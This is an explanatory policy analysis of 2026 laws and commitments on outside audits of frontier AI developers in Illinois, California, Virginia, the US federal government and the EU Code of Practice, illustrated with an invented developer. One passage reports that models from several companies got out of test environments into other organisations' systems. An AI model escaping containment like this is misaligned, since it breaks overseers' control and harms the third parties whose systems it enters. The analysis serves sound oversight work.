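The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. OpenAI argued that similar state laws, aimed at the most capable models and the worst harms, would together create a national standard and leave smaller companies free to innovate. Pritzker also presented the law as a substitute for federal action. When he signed it, he accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

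Anthropic, which will have to undergo the audits, endorsed the bill and helped shape it. Schweikert reports that late amendments drew on requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for regulation and wanted the audits to be rigorous. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor and what an audit should include, added protections for proprietary information, and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

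Opponents made three main arguments, the first of which was about cost. Jeremy Kudon, who leads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. Such firms will not have to hire auditors until they pass the $500 million revenue threshold. Kudon replied that this sum would become less remarkable as the industry grew, and that small companies that adapt powerful open models could also fall under the definition of a frontier developer. Those small companies would face only the Act's lighter duties, since only large developers need an audit.

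Kudon also complained that Illinois had departed from the framework it was supposed to share with California and New York. Illinois did depart from it, but an audit adds a check on a developer's safety practices without requiring different practices in each state.

The most serious objection was that nobody was ready to do the audits. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the original text to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. The amendments partly addressed this, but the trade group TechNet still objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress called the requirement premature for similar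 reasons. The NYU centre thinks the argument is weak, and first cites the law's effective date.

The delay gives auditors about 18 months from the signing of the law to prepare, but it does not create any standards. The objection is also weaker because the auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own written rules, which takes less scientific judgement than deciding whether a model is safe. This narrower task limits what the audit can find. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the bill was a positive step but worried that such modest requirements could become the long-term norm.

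### California will recognise assessors but not require them

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, makes California's Government Operations Agency responsible for recognising private assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its requirements for applicants, its criteria for choosing among them, and its procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that fail.

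Descriptions of the law name different authorities because the bill kept changing. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces summaries of successive versions, which gave the power first to the attorney general, then to a new commission, and finally to the Government Operations Agency. In July 2026, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee was still analysing a version that put the commission inside the Business and Consumer Services Agency. GovBuddy's summary also describes a commission, although the enacted text below it does not mention one. The Office of Senator McNerney names the Government Operations Agency.

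The last change of authority also reduced the state's role. In the July version, the commission would have written two sets of standards for assessing AI systems, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Under the enacted law, the agency sets criteria for assessors and identifies existing standards. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency considers whether the applicant's staff have enough expertise and whether the applicant can assess risk. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a say in who qualifies to assess them.

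An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant's operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses, and whether its financial relationships could affect its judgement. A recognised IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding that bear on its independence. The reports do not have to include findings about particular AI models.

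No developer has to use an IVO, and those that do get much less legal protection than the bill's early versions would have given them. The spring 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a model that a recognised body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another early version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

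Larkfield could therefore tell a court that it had commissioned such an audit, but the court would still decide for itself whether the company was at fault. This protects victims when a developer has paid for a lenient audit. It also gives developers little legal reason to pay for a strict one, so demand for strict audits will probably depend on customers, investors and insurers.

### A register of auditors

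AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The definition covers all AI, not only frontier models. A firm that checked whether Larkfield followed its safety framework would probably have to register, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. A laboratory that only measured whether Larkfield's model could carry out a cyberattack probably would not. The 2025 version of the bill set standards for audits under state statutes, according to California Senate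 Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The enacted wording appears to cover voluntary audits too, which matters because California does not require any audit of frontier developers.

To register, an auditor must list the California laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information with a statement that the state does not endorse the auditor. Auditors do not have to pass an examination or meet a minimum qualification to register, but once registered they must assign staff who together have the skills each audit needs.

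The register may be expensive to run. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the final version cost $5 million a year and registration fees covered all of it, 50 auditors would each pay $100,000 a year, which could keep small specialist groups from registering.

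The conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself disqualify it. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so a consultancy that designed Larkfield's filter could not later audit it. A firm also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role materially connected with the subject of the audit.

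The rule on moving from auditor to client is weaker. An individual auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit, but may do so as soon as that work ends. Earlier versions would have required a 12-month wait. An auditor who hopes to join Larkfield next year can therefore comply by waiting until the audit is finished to discuss a job.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register, but they satisfy the rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own professional standards. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board. These provisions may make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market than for AI specialists.

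Unlike the Illinois report, the report that AB 1405 requires must describe the limits of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. If Larkfield withheld its test log, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. But the auditor gives the report only to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. An auditor who breaks the rules gets a chance to correct the problem before risking removal from the register and referral to the attorney general.

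Auditors must also keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. This could be difficult for a firm checking a developer's compliance with Illinois and California law in a single audit, because Illinois lets the developer forbid the firm to keep copies. The timing is also inconvenient, because Illinois developers need auditors from 2028, a year before California's register has to open. Recognition as an IVO could help a firm demonstrate its competence in Illinois, but the Illinois Act gives that status no special weight.

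### Virginia studies a licence

Virginia has not yet decided whether to license IVOs. House Bill 797, by Delegate Cliff Hayes, originally let them apply for a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Legislators replaced the licensing plan with a study before Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the bill in April 2026. The bill passed the House 84 to 14 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes IVOs.

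Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider what risks AI poses in Virginia, whether they are measurable, what standards and methods already exist, what other states do and how much a framework would cost. It must also study licensing and which agency could run the framework, but only if it recommends one. The IVOs would check AI models and applications against best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage, a much wider range of harms than the catastrophic risks in the Illinois law.

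The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. Hayes had already said in October that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027, Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate*.

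## What have Washington and the AI companies promised about auditors?

No federal law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, and the federal government has so far relied on a promise from the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies committed to outside assessments of their safety controls. (On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Members of Congress have proposed mandatory checks, but none of their bills had become law by early December.

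### The four commitments

The accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix any problems;
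3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Large public companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. The board committee lets the outside auditor report to people above the managers whose work is under review. If a manager at Larkfield, the invented developer, had overruled the safety team, the auditor could tell directors who had no part in the decision. But those directors still serve the company, and they would decide whether to delay a profitable release.

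Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company signed the accord. Reports in September called Musk's company xAI, and the White House now lists it as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both companies earn far more than $500 million a year, so the Illinois audit requirement will apply to them if they train a large enough model.

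Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was reportedly the accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before the signing, where Zuckerberg discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg later sent a draft to other executives, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Administration officials also worked on the text, but Meta, one of the companies due for an audit, appears to have written the first version of the audit promise.

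The document has fewer than 400 words, according to the AFP report *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (New Vision, 2026), and the commitment to hire an outside assessor takes up fewer than 30 of them.

Recent incidents help explain why the companies signed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On the day of the signing, the New York Times, citing company emails, also reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). An auditor with access to internal messages might find such a warning early, but a tester who saw only the model would not.

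### Voluntary, with dates

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Zuckerberg called the accord a start. The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

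California law could make part of the promise enforceable. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a signatory that wrote a yearly outside assessment into its framework would have to carry out the assessment or amend the framework. The accord does not require companies to write the assessment into their frameworks.

The September text also set no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the six companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan lists the deadlines as follows.

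| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

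A company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably check. An early start could be useful if the auditor warns the company that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later assess its own work, which California's AB 1405 will forbid for the audits it covers.

The board committees may also have little to review in January. There is no deadline for starting or finishing an audit, so the directors could meet on time and hear only from the company's own staff. The January meeting is the only item on the list that the companies merely "aim" to achieve.

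The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the September accord, the outsider assesses whether a company's controls work. The December statement, quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the companies "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring suggests continuous work, while an assessment could be a single visit. The December wording could also mean that only the internal team does the monitoring.

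### What the companies have not promised

The accord does not define a qualified auditor. It allows either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", so one company could keep the promise by hiring an accounting firm to read its records and another by hiring a laboratory to attack its model, though neither check would be complete.

The standard is just as loose. The assessor must judge whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This is better than a paperwork test in one respect, because a control has to work, not just exist. If Larkfield had signed, its auditor could not honestly approve a filter that failed on the released model.

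But the company decides what counts as intended. Suppose Larkfield designs its filter to stop 80% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens. If it does, it is operating as intended, even though one request in five gets through. An auditor could approve it without considering whether 80% was enough. The minimum standards due in January might rule out such a low target, but they are "internal standards".

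The companies have made no public commitment about access either. The accord does not entitle the auditor to test the model, read the test logs or interview the safety team. Larkfield could give the auditor a summary of its filter tests but withhold the log showing which version its staff had used.

The findings go to the board committee. The companies have not promised to publish them or send them to the government. California's disclosure rule will reveal little, because a developer's summary of outside involvement does not have to include an auditor's criticisms. By contrast, Illinois will require a published report, with redactions, starting in 2028.

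### Complaints from the audit industry

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who sell audits. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells the kind of AI assurance that the accord may require. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the promise of independent assessment but objects that the companies have not specified who may do it, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the same commitment even if one's assessment was much less rigorous than the other's.

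Desai gives the example of an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope, runs some tests and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, although the scope excluded the largest risks. The problem is worse if the same firm helped design the controls. Desai also points out that a developer may dispute an unwelcome finding or press the evaluator to narrow the scope. A board committee, Desai notes, can only respond to a risk if the report describes it accurately.

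Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. Assessors should disclose commercial relationships before they start. Desai also thinks an assessment needs both technical evaluators, who understand attacks and model behaviour, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence.

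Schellman, Desai's firm, would gain from much of this. Accreditation, which Desai recommends where appropriate, would favour firms that already have it over small research groups that know more about frontier models. Schellman also has a commercial reason to describe auditing as a profession with decades of relevant experience, though little of that experience concerns models that could help someone build a weapon. Even so, the gaps are plain from the accord's wording.

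Another commercial auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). The auditor argues that rules would protect the public, and acknowledges that they would also protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors who do the work badly. Such competitors are a real danger under the accord, because a company that needs only to have hired somebody by 31 December has no reason to pay more for a stricter auditor, except for its own benefit or reputation.

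### A federal licence for auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a stricter rule almost four months before the accord. Under their discussion draft of 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), only a licensed IVO could carry out the Act's "audit and assessment" of a frontier developer. Neither the accord nor the Illinois law requires such a licence. The draft's definitions do not settle who would choose or pay the IVO for a particular audit.

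The IVO would audit whether the developer complied with the Act's transparency and audit rules, and assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Illinois auditors will mostly check only compliance. If an IVO found that Larkfield's filter stopped 80% of requests, as designed, it would still have to assess whether that was adequate.

The draft also sets a test for adequate safeguards, which must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose Larkfield expects its model to bring $2 billion of benefits, and the model has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the model passes easily. It would still pass with a 10% chance, which would raise the expected loss to $1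 billion.

This kind of test makes the auditor state a trade-off that usually stays hidden, and it allows a useful product to carry some risk. But higher profits could justify a greater danger to people who do not share in them. The definition provides no way to weigh deaths against economic benefits. The auditor would also need a probability for an event that has never happened, and if Larkfield supplied that estimate, the company could largely determine the result.

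The draft would cover smaller companies than the state audit laws do. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $50 million in revenue the year before. The threshold for a "large" developer is the familiar $500 million, but the definition of an audit refers to frontier developers of any size. A yearly audit would be a much greater financial burden for a company with $50 million in revenue than for Google.

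The government would see at least some of the results. The draft would establish CAISI in law, and the centre's duties would include analysing the audit reports that the Act requires. CAISI would use them, along with its own assessments, to develop guidelines and best practices. Officials could then compare developers, which no single company's board can do.

State audit laws might not survive. The draft has a section headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", which suggests that federal rules would replace state ones in that area. Illinois's condition that a federal standard include an equivalent audit would not prevent this. Replacing the Illinois audit with the draft's IVO audit would make the check broader. The risk for Illinois is that legislators keep the section on state laws but weaken the audits during negotiations, as California's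 legislators weakened the audits in SB 53.

### Bills with a regulator behind them

Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, one of three proposals that would give the government more power. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit wherever federal rules were weaker.

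The FRONTIER Act is the closest of the federal proposals to the state audit laws. The version before Congress in September would have required the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Transformer notes that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could then have the power to stop a release but no fixed standard for deciding when to use that power. Similarly, auditors could report a weak safeguard but would have no rule to measure it against.

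Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Outside tests would then serve as evidence for an official's decision, so a developer could not decide on its own to release a model after an unfavourable report.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would choose the evaluators, so a developer could not replace a strict one by hiring a different firm. An evaluator working in Larkfield's offices might also have noticed that engineers retrained the model after the filter test, which a yearly auditor could discover only months later. However, evaluators who share an office with a safety team for a long time may come to share its assumptions.

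The same draft would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, the companies' promised auditors would have been in place for well over a year by then.

### The companies and the White House disagree about compulsion

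OpenAI has moved towards compulsory audits. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the company published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same day as the Obernolte and Trahan draft and the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News, the company had not backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment before. Lehane supported only parts of the bill, so his endorsement does not cover everything a regulator might do with an auditor's findings.

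The company said in Illinois that it wanted a national standard, and that is probably one of its reasons. A federal audit requirement would be a more direct way to get one, and it would also bind competitors that have promised less.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants more than audits. After the White House meeting, he said that AI has "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants to slow the most dangerous steps enough for safety work to keep up.

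Under such a plan, a government would need more than the developer's word to decide sensibly whether to block a training run. Outside testers working inside the company would give officials a separate source of information while the training was still under way.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the industry it is meant to restrain. When a company asks for rules, the charge implies that an established developer can withstand legal expenses, audits and delays that would ruin a smaller rival, and that the safety argument is a cover for this advantage.

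The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because a well-meant rule can still shut out competitors. It would apply fairly well to a costly audit for every company with $50 million in revenue. It applies less well to a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successor, because that would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The suspicion also applies to the voluntary alternative. Under the accord, the companies set their own standards, choose their own auditors and receive the reports themselves, on terms that Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted.

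Trump's own objection is partly practical. At the September signing, he said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. His objection is hard to reconcile with an accord that relies on outside assessors. If the models are too complex for an inspector with legal powers, they are no easier for an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show.

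The administration has taken the same voluntary approach to government testing. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up early access to models for security agencies but gave them no power to block a launch. In Congress, Speaker Johnson said in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, and that consensus was hard to reach.

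Critics of self-regulation draw the opposite conclusion from the speed of change. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. An auditor hired under the accord cannot change that race, because a company that delays a model over an auditor's warning can lose ground to competitors that have more lenient auditors or never signed.

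## When does the EU Code of Practice require outside evaluators?

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has bound companies that offer the most capable models in Europe, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to have outside evaluators test a new model before release. They can skip this step if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one.

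### A voluntary code under a binding law

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Article 55 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*) requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but does not require an outside evaluator.

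The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the Commission also says the Code "does not impose obligations". A developer may satisfy Article 55 by other means, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

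According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not follow the Code must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that never uses outside evaluators should therefore expect to explain why to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

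The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Under Article 55 of the Act, developers would be legally presumed to comply only if they followed a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request.

The code's signatories include Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the commitment on outside evaluators but must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

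### What outside evaluators must do and receive

The main requirement, in Appendix 3.5 of the Code, is that signatories ensure "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. Every signatory must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. One evaluator may not have the expertise for all of them, so a developer could need several.

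Outside evaluators' tests are part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before putting a model on the market. They must meet the same scientific standards as the signatory's own tests. If the decision to release the model depends on a safeguard, the testing must include attempts to defeat it.

The Code requires outside evaluators to test the model, but lets the company carry out the yearly review of whether its safety framework is adequate and whether staff followed it. The Illinois audit is almost the reverse, since it checks compliance and need not include a test of the model. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for yearly independent audits, but the Code has no equivalent.

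Under the Code, an evaluator counts as independent if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its affiliates and the developer does not control its conclusions. The definition, which is broader than the Illinois rule, also calls for contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies. A laboratory that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting this definition. But the Code does not ban fees from the developer or cap their share of the evaluator's income, and the developer still chooses the evaluator.

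To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect trade secrets if they need to see any.

The developer must then give the outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Access may include the model's internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test.

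What the Code requires depends largely on the words "adequate" and "appropriate". In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. The Code also gives the 20 days only as an example, so a developer could defend a shorter test of a familiar kind.

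### The exemption for a model that is no riskier

The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. This exemption means developers don't have to repeat expensive tests on every minor release.

The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A model released in early 2025 can therefore serve as the reference even if no outside evaluator ever tested it.

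The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably make the new one materially riskier.

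The developer must leave a margin for uncertainty in the comparison. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

A company's most capable new model should usually fail the second condition, because it is built to outperform the previous one. The exemption is more useful for smaller and cheaper models. It also applies risk by risk, so a model that improved only at hacking might need outside testing for cybersecurity but not for biology.

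The weakness is that small increases in capability can add up. The Code does not clearly prevent a developer from using an exempted model as the reference for the next. Five releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could together amount to a large change that no outsider had tested. The AI Office would have to compare the developer's reports to notice this.

### The exemption for a failed search

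A developer may also proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early but fails to appoint a qualified one. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must promptly notify the evaluators it has identified. If it appoints nobody, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it does not have to delay the release.

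A practical reason for this exemption was that a shortage of evaluators could otherwise have kept even a careful signatory from releasing a model. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models.

But the Code does not say what pay, schedule or contract terms the developer must offer. A company could advertise a badly paid test with a strict ban on publication, receive no suitable applications and report that it had searched. The AI Office could reject that excuse, though only after examining how the company had searched.

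### A worked example

Larkfield, the invented developer with the outdated filter test, wants to sell its model in Europe and has signed the Code. The decision about outside testing for biological risk would go like this:

1. **Does the chapter apply?** Yes. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations, 30 times the level at which the Act presumes a model qualifies.
2. **Must Larkfield assess biological risk?** Yes, since it is among the four risks that every signatory must consider.
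3. **Does Larkfield have a safe reference model?** Yes. It released a smaller model in March 2025, knows that model well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.
4. **Is the new model similarly safe or safer?** No. On a benchmark about correcting mistakes in laboratory procedures, the old model scored 40% and the new one scores 60%.
5. **Can Larkfield appoint a qualified evaluator?** Yes. A laboratory with biologists and secure computers answers its public call and accepts the job.

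Larkfield therefore needs an outside evaluation. Its case for release depends on the filter, so the laboratory should attack the filter and may find the weakness that Larkfield's staff missed. The laboratory has to test the version that Larkfield will release, because engineers could repeat the original mistake if they retrain the model afterward.

Six months later, Larkfield builds a cheaper model with the same filter. It scores 55% on the laboratory benchmark and no higher than the first model on the others. If the first model's risks still appear acceptable, Larkfield can use it as the reference for the cheaper model and needs no outside test for biological risk. If Larkfield removes the filter from the cheaper model to make answers faster, the exemption no longer applies, because that model lacks a safeguard that the reference model has.

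### After release

Signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access once a model is on the market. The access covers the most capable version on sale, its written reasoning where available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. A model that is similarly safe or safer is again exempt, but failing to find evaluators does not exempt a signatory from this requirement.

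These evaluators resemble the independent researchers whom California's Working Group wanted. The Code forbids developers to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing users' data, endangering the public or using their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

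Outside security reviews are less certain, because the Code calls for regular independent reviews of a developer's protection against theft and sabotage only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company that considers its own security team good enough can do without them, even though an outside review might show that the company is overconfident.

### What the AI Office learns

Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain:

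- why the developer chose its outside evaluators, or how it qualified for an exemption;
- what access and resources the evaluators had, unless they tell the AI Office directly;
- whether and how their findings influenced the decision to release the model.

The developer must include in its Model Report any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires. The AI Office therefore sees more than the Illinois authorities will, and it learns the terms of access, which SB 53 does not require developers to disclose.

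If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send its full report up to 15 business days after releasing a model. It must provide an interim report in the meantime, but that report need not justify an exemption from outside evaluation. Officials might therefore not see the reason a model had no outside testing until three weeks after its release.

Signatories must publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they do not have to publish one for a similarly safe or safer model. They also do not have to state in the summary which exemption from outside evaluation they used.

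### How the duty changed during drafting

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, over three rounds of consultation that drew more than 1,600 written submissions. The Decoder reported that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by, for example, the AI Office and suitable third parties. This wording left developers plenty of room to dispute how much testing was "sufficient".

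By the third draft in March 2025, outside assessment had become the most contentious measure, according to the *Position Statement* of interface, a European think tank. Industry opposed it, while interface wanted it to be the default, with an exemption only if a developer could find no qualified assessor within four weeks. The think tank argued that a predictable requirement would encourage new evaluation organisations to enter the market.

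The final text is close to that proposal. Outside evaluation is the default, and the 20-business-day call given as an example lasts four weeks. The resemblance does not prove that interface persuaded the drafters, who had many other submissions to consider. The drafters also kept a second exemption, for similarly safe models, that interface's proposal would have excluded. And interface wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, but the Code only lists the qualifications evaluators need and leaves each developer to apply them.

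The final duty is clearer than the first draft about who may test and what they need, but it no longer names the AI Office as a possible pre-release tester. The Commission's testing now depends on its separate powers under the Act. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so developers and their critics will be able to debate the exemptions again by the summer of 2027.

### The Commission can run its own tests

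Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or when officials need to investigate a systemic risk. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a systemic risk investigation by issuing an alert. The AI Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives. It can then test the model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so.

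The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission may demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including more access than the company's own employees have. It can set a deadline and make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers tried. Larkfield could negotiate over access with a hired laboratory, but it would risk a fine if it tried to do so with the Commission.

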